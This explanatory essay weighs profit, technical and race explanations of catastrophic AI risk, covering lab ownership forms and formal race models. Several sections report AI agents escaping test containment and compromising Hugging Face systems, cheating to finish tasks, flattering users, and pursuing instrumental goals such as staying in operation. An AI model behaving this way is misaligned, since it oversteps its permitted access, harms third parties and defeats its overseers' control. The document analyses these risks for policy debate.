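# Whether blaming profit incentives misdiagnoses catastrophic AI risk

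## What is in dispute, and the terms it needs

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that advanced artificial intelligence causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. People who take this risk seriously disagree about its cause. Many campaigners and officials blame companies that put profit before safety. Critics reply that nobody yet knows how to make a very capable AI system reliably safe, so a charity or government that built the same system would create much the same risk. Others blame competition between developers, whether or not they seek profit. The disagreement matters for policy because a law that changes who owns an AI company would do little to reduce the risk if ownership isn't the cause.

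### The Hugging Face attack

People have applied all three explanations to the same event in July 2026. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, was testing how well its models could break into computers. The models ran as agents, programs that carry out long tasks on a computer without a person directing each step. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around the controls that should have isolated them from the internet. They then compromised parts of the company's own research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a firm that hosts AI models and datasets.

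In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* blames an internal culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

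In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio discussed the same incidents but focused on how developers train their models. He expects such behaviour to grow more severe as models grow more capable, unless developers change the principles of that training. Five state legislators who sponsored AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California instead warned of a catastrophe from the labs' "rush to build highly capable AI systems" before solving the safety problems (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). Their statement, which does not use the word "profit", asked the labs to agree on a common pace that outsiders could verify.

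In response to the lawsuit, an OpenAI spokesperson told Boone that the state seemed to be singling the company out over a challenge that every major lab has identified. That diagnosis suits OpenAI's defense. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, has objected to this kind of explanation. She argues in the institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that basic engineering practice would have prevented the attack, and that stories about models with a will of their own excuse the company.

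The claim could be true even though it is convenient. The attack could happen only because the models were disposed to cheat and the containment and monitoring around them were weak. Khlaaf is addressing the containment and Bengio the disposition. The state's complaint includes both, since it calls the attack foreseeable and alleges that OpenAI knew its models "do not behave predictably". A careful company might have contained the same unpredictable models better.

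### Misalignment, and how training can produce it

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals or behaves in ways that its developers did not intend. It does not require malice. Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, that the agent had not gone rogue but had cheated to complete a task somebody gave it.

Bengio describes two stages in making a model. In pretraining, the model learns to imitate an enormous amount of human writing, along with images and video. The people who wrote that text had goals, so the patterns the model learns carry traces of those goals. The second stage, reinforcement learning, is training by trial and error. The model attempts something and receives a score, and an automatic procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers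 use this procedure to teach the model to reason step by step on problems with checkable answers, complete tasks with software tools, and behave in ways that human raters approve of.

The gap is between the score and what the developers intended. If a rater likes flattery and gives flattering answers high marks, the trained model will flatter people, which researchers call sycophancy. A model scored on finishing tasks may learn to finish them by whatever route works, including routes that nobody thought to forbid. Bengio adds that staying in operation, learning about the surroundings and gaining control over them are useful for almost any final aim. Researchers call these instrumental goals, and a system can act on them even if no one specified them. When Bengio writes that a model "seeks" something, he means only that it behaves as if it did, so his argument does not depend on the model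 being conscious.

Developers cannot simply open up an AI model and correct it. *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs*, a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned of extinction, says this is because automated processes "grow" modern AI systems and no person designs them. One of its examples is Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. After xAI told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them, Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and posted antisemitic remarks. xAI seems unlikely to have profited from this, and Musk reported that adjusting the instructions had not worked.

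It takes further steps to get from chatbots that are rude, or even commit break-ins, to human extinction, and not everyone accepts those steps. The best-known case for them is in Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* summarizes the book as claiming that a superintelligent AI, one far better than people at everything, could destroy humanity if it wanted to, that it would almost surely want something whose side effects kill us, and that every existing plan to prevent this will fail. Such an AI would not need to hate people. If it had other goals and no particular wish to protect us, it might use up what we need to live.

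The reviewer accepts the first of those steps but says the book made no progress on the next, which is whether anyone could shape an AI's wants so that it spares us. The reviewer also objects that the authors offer little argument that nobody could build a superintelligence that answers questions well yet has no long-term goals. The reviewer still thinks rushing ahead is insane. MIRI points out that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have signed a statement acknowledging a risk of extinction.

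AI could cause a catastrophe without being misaligned. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and places loss of control among the malfunctions. A terrorist using a perfectly obedient model to build a pathogen would fall under malicious use. The dispute over profit is mostly about loss of control, because critics can say that a well-meaning owner would make no difference to that risk.

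### Three claims that slogans run together

Take a slogan of the type "AI companies are gambling with our lives for money". A person who agrees with it may be agreeing to any of these:

- (a) Profit makes companies build advanced AI, and hurry.
- (b) Profit makes the systems misaligned.
- (c) Without profit, development would be safe.

There is good reason to believe claim (a), which is about motive and speed. Maroussia Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, a study of corporate structure for the AI Now Institute, points to the cost of training and running the models, which forces every developer to keep raising money. Lévesque notes that Anthropic disclosed an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026, so "profit" here can't mean profit already earned. The pressure on such a company comes from its need for customers and investors,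 and from the hope of large profits later.

Claim (b) is about what happens during training, and (a) does not establish it. A modest version of (b) seems plausible. A company that sells a chatbot wants people to enjoy it, so it may train too hard on approval and get more flattery. Bengio would partly agree, since he holds companies accountable for the path they chose and thinks another path is open. The stronger version, that the profit motive is what makes trained systems diverge from their makers' intentions, is harder to defend. If a charity trained a system on a score that only approximated what it wanted, that system could diverge too.

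Claim (c) is a counterfactual about the residual risk, which is the risk that would remain if the same system were built without any commercial pressure. Someone can be certain of (a) and still reject (c). Much of the dispute consists of one side giving evidence for (a) and the other rebutting (c), and both can be right.

### The profit, technical and race diagnoses

The **profit diagnosis** is the view that the danger comes mainly from companies putting commercial gain before safety. Lévesque states its premise, writing that the leading companies, whatever their stated missions, "all ultimately move to the beat of the market". Lévesque is writing about whether companies keep promises to benefit humanity, which is broader than extinction, so the quotation supports (a) more directly than the rest. The California Attorney General comes closer to the full diagnosis by tying a culture of growth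 to the loss of control over AI agents. The Attorney General also objects in the complaint that governments, businesses and members of the public should not have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from the companies' experiments. Economists call such a cost an externality, because it falls on people other than those who decide on the activity. This is probably the best argument for the profit diagnosis, and it doesn't require anyone to be greedy, only to put other people's safety at risk.

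Müller and Spielkamp hold a view that is easy to confuse with this one. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the group AlgorithmWatch, they also distrust the companies. But they think that talk of superintelligence draws attention away from present harms and suits the industry, because such a remote risk doesn't threaten anyone's current business. They doubt that the debate should centre on extinction, and they do not claim that profit will cause it.

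The **technical diagnosis** is the view that the danger comes mainly from nobody knowing how to make very capable AI reliably safe. MIRI holds this view, and so do some of the people building AI. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling up responsibly at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Alignment here means getting a system's goals to match its developers' intentions. Like most statements of the technical diagnosis, Pachocki's is about speed as well as ignorance, because not knowing how to control dangerous capabilities causes harm only if someone gets close to building them.

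The **race diagnosis** is the view that the danger comes mainly from rivalry to be first, whether the prize is money, prestige or national power. Employees of the leading labs expressed this view in "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter of July 2026 that the blogger thezvi reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They wrote that "each company—and country—is under intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) describes the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by pressing on whatever the others do, but all of them end up worse off than if they had all stopped. Protesters have taken up the idea too, and *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (Huo, 2026) includes a picture of a San Francisco march called "Stop the AI Race" in its coverage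 of the controversy.

The profit and race diagnoses predict different things when only one of the two pressures is present, though they can look like one view because companies race for money. Two governments competing for military advantage have no shareholders, but the race diagnosis implies that they will cut corners. If a single company has shareholders but no rivals, the profit diagnosis predicts trouble, while the race diagnosis predicts that the trouble will ease.

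Many people hold more than one of these views. Bengio attributes misbehaviour to training, but in *Introducing LawZero* he announced a nonprofit research organisation founded "to prioritize safety over commercial imperatives". Bores and colleagues blame a rush, but they consider it dangerous because the problems of alignment are still unsolved. The disagreement is about which cause is the main one, which is why each definition includes the word "mainly".

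### The legal forms

If profit incentives are to blame, the kind of organization that develops the AI matters a great deal. Lévesque describes how OpenAI went from a nonprofit to a "capped-profit" hybrid and then to a public benefit corporation. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation with a trust attached, and Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, an ordinary company.

| Form | What the directors must do | Where the gains go | Example |
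|---|---|---|---|
| Charity (nonprofit) | Pursue the charitable purpose | Back into that purpose; there are no shareholders | OpenAI at its founding |
| Capped-profit company | Follow the charity that controls it | To investors up to a fixed limit, then to the charity | OpenAI in its middle years |
| Public benefit corporation | Weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns | To shareholders, without a cap | OpenAI's present operating company; Anthropic |
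| Ordinary company | Serve the company and its shareholders | To shareholders, without a cap | Alphabet |

Directors of a public benefit corporation have a duty to weigh its public purpose against shareholders' interests. Directors who consider the public purpose and then decide in the shareholders' favor may well have met that duty.

Two further arrangements concern who chooses or commands the directors, and can be added to a company in the table. Under nonprofit control, a charity's board has the legal power to direct the company. With a trust such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, trustees elect directors, so shareholders don't pick the whole board. Neither arrangement removes the need for investors' money. Campaigners against OpenAI's restructuring fought largely over how much power the charity would keep.

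### What would count as a misdiagnosis

A diagnosis can name the wrong cause. Blaming profit would be this simple kind of mistake if commercial pressure had no effect on how quickly or carefully anyone built dangerous systems, but few critics claim that.

More often they think the profit diagnosis gives a real cause too much weight. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system carries a 10 percent chance of catastrophe as companies now build it and would carry an 8 percent chance without commercial pressure. Profit would then be a serious cause, but a campaign calling it the main one would mislead the public. If removing the pressure lowered the chance to 1 percent instead, the campaign would be about right.

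Shares like these are hard to assign when a disaster requires several things to go wrong together. If there is a 50 percent chance that a model is disposed to do serious harm, and a 20 percent chance that the safeguards fail when it is, the chance of harm is 0.5 × 0.2, or 10 percent. Halving either number halves the risk, so there is no reason to single out one as "the" cause, and it is more useful to ask which one people can reduce. The answer may change with the technology. Better safeguards might well have stopped the agents in July 2026. But if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that no safeguards could contain a superintelligence, the chance of failure rises to nearly 100 percent for everyone, however careful, and the only way left to reduce the risk is to change the model's disposition. The profit diagnosis could therefore be mistaken about extinction even if it is correct about Hugging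 Face.

Finally, a diagnosis can be right about the cause but lead to the wrong remedy. Commercial pressure may make OpenAI hurry, for example, but giving its charity more power might still achieve little if the charity's board kept the same training methods and faced the same rivals. The technical diagnosis can fail in the same way if people fund safety research that a company in a hurry then ignores. A poor diagnosis can also lead to a useful remedy. A court order for stronger containment and monitoring would make OpenAI's tests safer even if growth had nothing to do with the attack.

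## The argument that ownership would not fix misalignment, and the replies

Critics who think ownership is beside the point start from what developers can't yet do. Their argument has four steps:

1. Nobody knows how to make a very capable AI system reliably pursue the goals its builders intend.
2. The trouble lies in the training methods. Developers adjust a model until its behaviour scores well, which doesn't settle what it will aim at once it is more capable or its circumstances change.
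3. A charity or a government would use the same methods, because nobody has better ones.
4. So a change of owner would leave the trouble in place.

Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) predict in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that everyone on Earth will die if "any company or group, anywhere on the planet" builds a superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques" and anything like the present understanding of AI. These conditions concern technique and knowledge, not ownership.

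On the book's website, *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely* considers a single international institute that works on AI while a ban holds everyone else back. This is the most favourable owner one could design, since it has neither shareholders nor rivals. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a team of alchemists can't turn lead into gold any more than one alchemist can, and that given how little anyone knows, "it doesn't matter who's in charge". If they are right, it is a misdiagnosis to blame either profit or the race between developers.

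Yudkowsky had already made this argument in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), which called for a shutdown with no exceptions for governments or militaries, since the technology "can have no true owner". He was tempted to make one exception, for systems trained only on problems in biology, without text from the internet, and stopped before they could talk or plan. That exception depends entirely on what the system learns, so it would apply no matter who ran the system.

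### Where the argument is open to doubt

Elon Musk's trouble with Grok illustrates the claim about training methods. Musk wants an AI that seeks the truth. According to *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, another page on the book's website, Grok sometimes answered as if it were Musk, which his company xAI did not want. The company eventually had to order it not to look up what Musk or xAI had said on controversial topics. Musk then proposed to train new versions on cleaner data. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that training a model to seek truth doesn't make it robustly care about truth. Musk controlled the company and had a clear goal, but he still didn't get the model he wanted. However, xAI is in a hurry, so the episode doesn't show that a patient owner would have failed.

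There is also disagreement about how badly the methods fail. The Argument's reviewer points out that an AI asked for the sum of two and two will answer four every time, so developers can train some behaviour reliably. Yudkowsky and Soares think that a good outcome requires solving a much harder problem. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) are far more dismissive of the danger in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They run Mechanize, a company that works on automating labour, and they have an obvious interest in the answer because their critics tell them that their work will destroy the world. If they are right, the danger is small under any owner, which would not support the profit diagnosis either.

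The claim that every builder would use the same methods is easier to challenge, because owners choose the methods. Bengio, who founded the nonprofit LawZero, believes that developers could train AI on different principles. If his alternative works and companies neglect it because it sells less well, ownership matters a good deal, though only through the choice of method. If it doesn't work, LawZero will face the same unsolved problem as everyone else, despite its good motives.

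An owner can also decline to build. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a public institute would keep declining for long. They expect its head to be a bureaucrat who thinks approving research is part of the job. That person would have to refuse, probably for decades, thousands of proposals from scientists promising a cure for cancer. They cite the Chernobyl test and the launch of the space shuttle Challenger, which officials went ahead with after repeated delays because another delay would have been embarrassing. They say they are less confident about this than about machine intelligence.

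This argument is about institutions, which fits a little awkwardly with the statement that it doesn't matter who is in charge. In the book, too, they extrapolate from "institutional conduct" as well as from technical knowledge. They seem to think that no institution now in prospect would be careful enough, which is a weaker claim than that care makes no difference. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, is more hopeful about institutions. He would merge the leading AI efforts into one secure and transparent project, a "CERN for AI" named after the European physics laboratory. If the alchemist comparison is right, that project would be better run but would still be attempting something that can't be done.

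People also use the argument to support more than it shows. Even if all four steps are correct, they show only that a fault in the system would survive a change of owner. The risk might still change, because it also depends on the owner's decisions about how soon to build the system, how long to test it and what to connect it to.

### The dispute over Lovely's Jacobin article

Freelance journalist Garrison Lovely's cover story for the socialist magazine Jacobin drew a direct reply on this point. Lovely described a conflict between trillion-dollar companies trying to make AI more powerful and profitable, and civil society groups whose values clash with profit. He summed it up as capitalism against humanity.

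One reader agreed that competition under capitalism speeds up AI and makes safety harder, but denied that another economic system would do much better. The Soviet Union had no capitalists, yet it built nuclear and biological weapons, and in 1980 it spent a larger share of its output on research and development than the United States, Japan or Germany. The reader saw no sign that it handled these technologies more safely, and pointed to the accidents at Sverdlovsk and Chernobyl. The reader also cited China, whose government sets many of the AI industry's priorities and directs or provides part of the investment, for security, control and strategic competition as well as growth. The reader saw no reason why the state would lose interest in AI if China's markets disappeared.

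A second reader, who favours capitalism, nevertheless partly supported Lovely's argument. This reader said that progress in AI depends on amassing computers, and that capitalism rewards people for owning productive equipment. A planned economy could in theory spend a fifth of its output on computers, but the officials who decided to do so would gain little more than anyone else, whereas investors who expect huge returns would spend the money willingly. The second reader added that this could be a reason to favour capitalism or to restrain it, depending on whether one thinks fast progress is good. The first reader accepted that AI progress is probably faster under capitalism, but still thought the difference too small to make the economic system a useful way to understand extinction risk or a useful place to intervene.

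Lovely conceded in reply that he had tried to describe the world as it is, without claiming much about a different system. He also acknowledged that the philosopher David Chalmers had told him in an interview that socialist societies would feel strong pressure to build human-level AI too. But he thought it significant that the leading developers were all corporations. In his view, a company that automates labour cuts its largest costs and keeps the gain, while a government has to weigh any economic or military advantage against stability and popular support, both of which mass automation threatens. He also treated extinction risk as an externality, and argued that governments are more likely to pay to reduce it while companies are more likely to pass it on to everyone else. He had seen claims that China's leaders cared more about narrow tools such as facial recognition than about general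 AI, but had not looked into them.

Neither side had the comparison it needed. Soviet research spending shows that a state without shareholders can put enormous effort into dangerous technology, but not that it would have chosen to develop AI. Corporations' lead in AI is weak evidence too, because no rich, non-capitalist country has the same access to chips. The two sides also disagreed less than they seemed to. Both thought that capitalism speeds up AI, and Lovely did not say that socialist AI would be safe.

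### From "capitalism" to "stop"

Lovely has since published a book, *Obsolete* (2026). In his announcement, *“Sam Altman Would Hate It.” My Book Obsolete is Available for Preorder*, he says he had looked for moderate proposals that wouldn't get him written off as naive, such as building a way to pause AI. He now thinks the only adequate way to avoid the dangers of machines that can fully replace human labour is to stop. He says he first had to convince himself that this was possible, and that the Nuclear Freeze movement, which he credits with changing Ronald Reagan's position on arms control, helped persuade him.

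The book also gives a wider account of what could go wrong, which Lovely calls the "Alignment Polycrisis" and divides into four layers. The technical layer is getting machines to do what their developers want, and the normative layer is ensuring that developers want the right things. In the economic layer, unregulated competitors will "do whatever amount of alignment helps them compete best", and in the geopolitical layer, fear of foreign adversaries contributes to a race to the bottom. Lovely adds that a solution to the alignment problem would be neither necessary nor sufficient. It would not be sufficient, presumably, because perfectly obedient machines could still put everyone out of work, with the proceeds going to their owners.

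Lovely's account therefore includes technical failure, and the remedy he settles on is close to the worldwide ban that Yudkowsky and Soares want. They would stop development because they think nobody can control the AI, while Lovely would stop it even if somebody could.

### The case for blaming profit

The externality argument is the strongest part of that case, and some invented figures show how it works. Suppose a company could lower the chance of a worldwide disaster by one percentage point by delaying a release for six months, which would cost it $10 billion. The company is worth $500 billion, and its shareholders can't lose more than that. The delay is therefore worth one percent of $500 billion, or $5 billion, to them, so they do better by releasing without it. If the disaster would cost the world one year of economic output, roughly $100 trillion, the same delay is worth $1 trillion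 to the world, even ignoring the deaths. The company can therefore make the wrong choice even if nobody in it is wicked or misjudges the odds.

Shareholders would die in a catastrophe too, which may make them more careful, but their own lives are a tiny part of what is at stake. The same reasoning applies to governments to a lesser degree. The United States has about 4 percent of the world's people, so an American government that cared equally about every citizen and about nobody else would still ignore most of the harm. A charity's board is in a similar position unless it takes its duty to humanity very seriously. The externality argument shows that the people who decide bear too little of the risk, and shareholders are an extreme case.

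Profit also affects whether anyone can correct the mistake. A company that stands to lose billions from a safety rule has the motive and the money to lobby against it. In his Jacobin article, Lovely observed that an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would probably be the most valuable thing in existence, and that switching it off might be harder than switching off the New York Stock Exchange. He is describing a political obstacle, which would arise even if the AI did nothing to resist. A defence ministry that relied on the system would presumably fight to keep it running too.

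Capital costs also determine who can reach the frontier. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) describes how AI grew from a small academic field into a central part of many of the largest companies' strategies, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Few organisations can raise that much without promising investors a return. A cautious charity can either stay small or take the money and the obligations that come with it. So even if every kind of owner would behave the same way at the frontier, profit would still help explain why the frontier is moving this fast.

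Some public projects operate outside this system. In *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) praise Apertus, a model that Swiss universities, research funders and supercomputing centres built together. These institutions trained it only on data validated as licensed for AI use, on existing public computers powered by hydroelectricity. Ownership evidently affected those choices. But Apertus is not among the strongest models, and Schneier and Sanders don't say its builders found a new answer to misalignment.

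Schneier and Sanders's treatment of sycophancy may be more useful here. They class it as a technological problem, then ask why it has lasted. Developers have made real progress on getting models to use the web and email and to stay within their guardrails. Schneier and Sanders think developers have tried less hard to reduce flattery and false confidence, which please users. On this account, profit can matter without creating a failure, because it influences which failures get fixed.

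It is uncertain how far that extends to extinction. An AI that ignores instructions is a bad product, so companies have a commercial reason to fix disobedience that customers notice. They have much less reason to look for a fault that would appear only in a far more capable system, or once in a million tasks. A patient owner might look harder, but the technical diagnosis raises the question of whether that owner would know what to do after finding such a fault.

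### Belief and ambition

Some observers think money is not the developers' main motive. The Argument's reviewer says the companies are sincere when they talk about superintelligence, and that their leaders "drank deeply from the well" of an early-2000s movement that expected machines to surpass humans and in which Yudkowsky was prominent. According to the reviewer, some of these leaders think it would be good for superior machines to replace humans, while others think superintelligence is inevitable and that it would be better if they built it. The reviewer concedes that some simply want to top the list of billionaires.

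Malo Bourgon, the head of MIRI, made a similar point on the podcast Clearer Thinking. He wouldn't claim to know what the chief executives are thinking, but noted that many of them had written about these ideas "long before they were billionaires". Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, connects the ambition with the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill, who asked what would follow from valuing future people as much as those now alive. If humanity might one day have quadrillions of descendants, AI could matter more than almost any present problem. These ideas appealed to the rationalists, an online movement that grew up around websites such as LessWrong. The people now calling for a ban also came from some of the same circles, so the ideas can lead people to seek a ban as well as to build AI.

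In *Superintelligence Is a Fairy Tale, But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport applies this explanation to a hacking test. He believes the developers were desperate to do well on the test because they saw it as a milestone toward superintelligence. He calls their behaviour negligent and compares it to sending a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto the interstate in the hope that one would avoid crashing long enough to win a contest. He concedes that OpenAI's interest in selling shares to the public might also have created pressure to score well. Both motives would have produced the same carelessness, so we can't tell from the incident how much each contributed.

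If belief in superintelligence is the main motive, removing profit would leave leaders who still wanted to hurry, and OpenAI did begin as a nonprofit. But they would still need money for data centres. Twenty years ago, people who expected superintelligence could do little more than write about it. Investors hoping for profit have since given them the means to try to build it, and talk of superintelligence helps to raise the money. Ideology probably explains much of the founders' desire to build it, and profit much of their ability to. A government that came to share the founders' beliefs could replace the investors, though.

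### How large is the residual risk?

Most of these arguments concern the size of the residual risk, the part that doesn't come from commercial pressure. Some of that residual can still come from haste, because people can hurry for reasons other than money. The table shows two ways to split a 20 percent chance of catastrophe. All its numbers are invented.

| Source of risk | If profit is the main cause | If profit is a minor cause |
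|---|---:|---:|
| Training methods that fail even a patient builder | 3 points | 15 points |
| Haste from rivalry between states, prestige or belief | 2 points | 2 points |
| **Residual risk** | **5 points** | **17 points** |
| Haste from commercial pressure | 15 points | 3 points |
| **Total risk** | **20 points** | **20 points** |

Removing commercial pressure cuts the risk from 20 percent to 5 percent in the first case, but only to 17 percent in the second.

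Much of the evidence in this dispute fits both columns equally well. Proof that a company skipped a safety test to beat a competitor would show that commercial haste adds some risk, but not whether it adds 3 points or 15. If current methods were shown to fail in a university laboratory, we would know only that the residual risk is above zero. To choose between the columns, we would need to know how much safer a developer could make the same system by taking more time, and nobody has built that version to compare.

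Reform could also be worthwhile even if it left most of the danger in place. With about 8 billion people alive, lowering the chance of extinction by 3 percentage points would save 240 million lives in expectation. A reform with that effect would be among the best things any government has ever done.

Yudkowsky and Soares would reject both columns. They put the total near 100 percent for anyone who builds a superintelligence by present methods, with nearly all of it in the top row. An older text from Yudkowsky's circle leaves more room for haste as a cause. Arbital's *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* compares a responsible project, which hurries where it can but keeps its chance of success above 25 percent, with one that cuts every corner and produces an unaligned superintelligence. Readers could vote on whether the responsible project would take at least 50 percent longer,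 or two years longer. If so, a careful team would need six years where a reckless one needed four. The 25 percent is a condition of the comparison, not a forecast. Someone who accepted it as a forecast would believe that care could prevent catastrophe in at least a quarter of cases, but that up to three quarters of the risk might remain even if developers acted responsibly.

The Arbital comparison also shows a problem with adding the parts together, because time spent on care can improve the methods. If ending commercial pressure gave researchers ten more years, and they used them to learn how to align the system, the top row of the table would shrink too. Profit would then account for more of the risk than the table shows. If alignment is so hard that ten years would make little difference, the extra time would mostly postpone the danger. The disagreement about profit therefore depends partly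 on how hard alignment is, which people on both sides often leave out.

### Whether anyone claims that development would be safe without profit

The critics are arguing against claim (c), that AI development would be safe without profit incentives. It is hard to find a writer who makes that claim.

The science-fiction author Ted Chiang came close to this view in 2021, when he said that "most fears about AI are best understood as fears about capitalism", a line Schneier and Sanders quote. But Chiang said "most", and he was talking about what people fear. Schneier and Sanders call the gaps in our political and economic systems the "primary influence" on how people develop and use AI. They oppose slowing its improvement and would rely on taxes, antitrust law and wider duties for corporations. One would expect that programme from someone who thought the residual risk was small. Yet their main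 point is that technological problems are separate from capitalist ones, and Schneier also supplied a cover quotation for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, praising its treatment of "the very real risks of AI".

Matthew Butterick's *Extinction-level capitalism* has a title that sounds like claim (c), but he is most concerned that AI which works as intended will concentrate capital and corrode liberal democracy. He chose this risk because it requires no malfunction. Since his argument is about AI that does what its owners want, it doesn't show whether an AI built by a charity would follow the charity's wishes.

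*We are fighting a shared battle*, an essay addressed to people who work on AI risk, comes closest to asserting outright that changing ownership would fix misalignment. It identifies the "root cause" of AI's harms, existential or not, as AI companies' power to make unilateral decisions that affect large swathes of humanity without oversight. If that is the root cause, removing it should remove the harms. But the complaint is about unaccountable power, so it would also apply to a charity with the same freedom to act alone, and might not apply to a profitable company under strict supervision.

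The introduction to Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), a review of Lovely's book, says that managing the risks "will mean taking on the concentrated power of the AI industry". This treats a fight with the industry as necessary but doesn't promise that winning would be enough. Aguirre also emphasises the companies' money, but his subtitle calls for closing the gates to superintelligence, which would stop a charity as well as a company.

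So the critics are mostly refuting something that their opponents imply or leave open. The refutation still has a point, because people may hear claim (c) in a slogan whose author never meant it. Surveys can test whether they do. For example, The Argument's reviewer accepts that if anyone built a general superintelligence of the kind Yudkowsky and Soares describe, everybody would die. Asked to make the case as a presidential candidate, the same reviewer would say, "No company has the right to hand over humanity's future to AIs."

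## Mathematical models of development races

Both sides of the dispute over profit can agree that haste adds to the danger. They disagree about what causes the haste and how much safer AI would be without it. Economists have studied these questions with models of rivals racing to build the same technology. These models can represent money, rivalry and technical difficulty separately, so a researcher can change any of the three and see how the danger in the model changes. The models can't be used to measure the actual risk, because most of their numbers are guesses.

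### A race that doesn't need money

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, based on its skill and resources, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

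A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who builds the AI as long as it works, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the best team leads the second by an amount Δ. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing the race. How much that is depends on the second team:

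1. If the second team lets the leader win with safety s, it can expect s × (1 − e).
2. To win instead, it must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, and its expected payoff is then almost s − Δ.
3. It has no reason to do this as long as s − Δ is no greater than s × (1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e exceeds 1. This is an equilibrium, meaning that no team would gain by changing its choice alone. With a lead of 0.4 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60 percent. If enmity falls to 0.5 and the lead stays the same, safety rises to 0.8 and the chance of disaster falls to 20 percent.

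The formula has no term for money. The prize could be a fortune, a scientific reputation or military superiority, so the model fits rival governments and charities as well as companies. Two charities could have high enmity if each thought the other would misuse the technology. The Argument's reviewer attributed a similar view to AI company leaders who think it would be better if they built superintelligence themselves. A charity that didn't mind who succeeded would have no enmity and would take every precaution. In this model, ownership can therefore affect precautions only by changing how much the owner minds losing.

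Later models of rivalry between states also leave out shareholders. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries choosing between racing and a moratorium, and concludes that self-interest could lead them to the moratorium. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the players race however severe the catastrophe would be, because it enters every player's payoff in the same way and cancels out when a player compares waiting with going ahead. This result holds only if waiting does not reduce a player's own exposure, since a country whose restraint made disaster less likely would have a reason to wait.

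Profit can still affect the race through enmity. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) added a pledge by every company to donate part of any enormous profits from AI. Suppose enmity is 1 and the winner must give away half. If the losers value those donations as highly as a victory of their own, enmity falls to 0.5, and the leader in the earlier example raises its safety from 0.4 to 0.8. If they consider the donations 40 percent as bad as a disaster, enmity falls only to 0.625 and safety rises to 0.64. A limit on profit could thus make a race safer if the racers want profit, but it would give two governments seeking military superiority little reason to change course.

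### Gan's model of three companies

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams make a single choice. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), instead follows three labs through a "takeoff period", which begins with an AI that can automate machine learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan takes the main inputs from an example by the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group. At full speed the period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, which Gan interprets as misalignment. These figures are judgments, and 75 percent is high compared with the medians of 5 to 10 percent that Gan cites from surveys of AI researchers.

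Each lab divides its computing power among customers, research that makes its AI more capable, and safety research. At full speed, the shares are 45, 50 and 5 percent. Computing power doubles every six months whatever a lab does, so a lab that goes slowly has more of it later. Halving the share for capability research to 25 percent therefore delays the end of the period by only about four months.

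**Hazard.** The hazard is the chance per month of a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet:

hazard = (h + k × v) × exp(−S)

Here h is the danger of operating the current model for a month, k is the danger of each further unit of capability, v is the speed of progress and S is accumulated safety knowledge. A year of safety research at the usual share cuts all later hazard to about 36 percent of what it would have been. Going slowly gives researchers more time to learn before each step, but it also means more months operating a model that is already dangerous.

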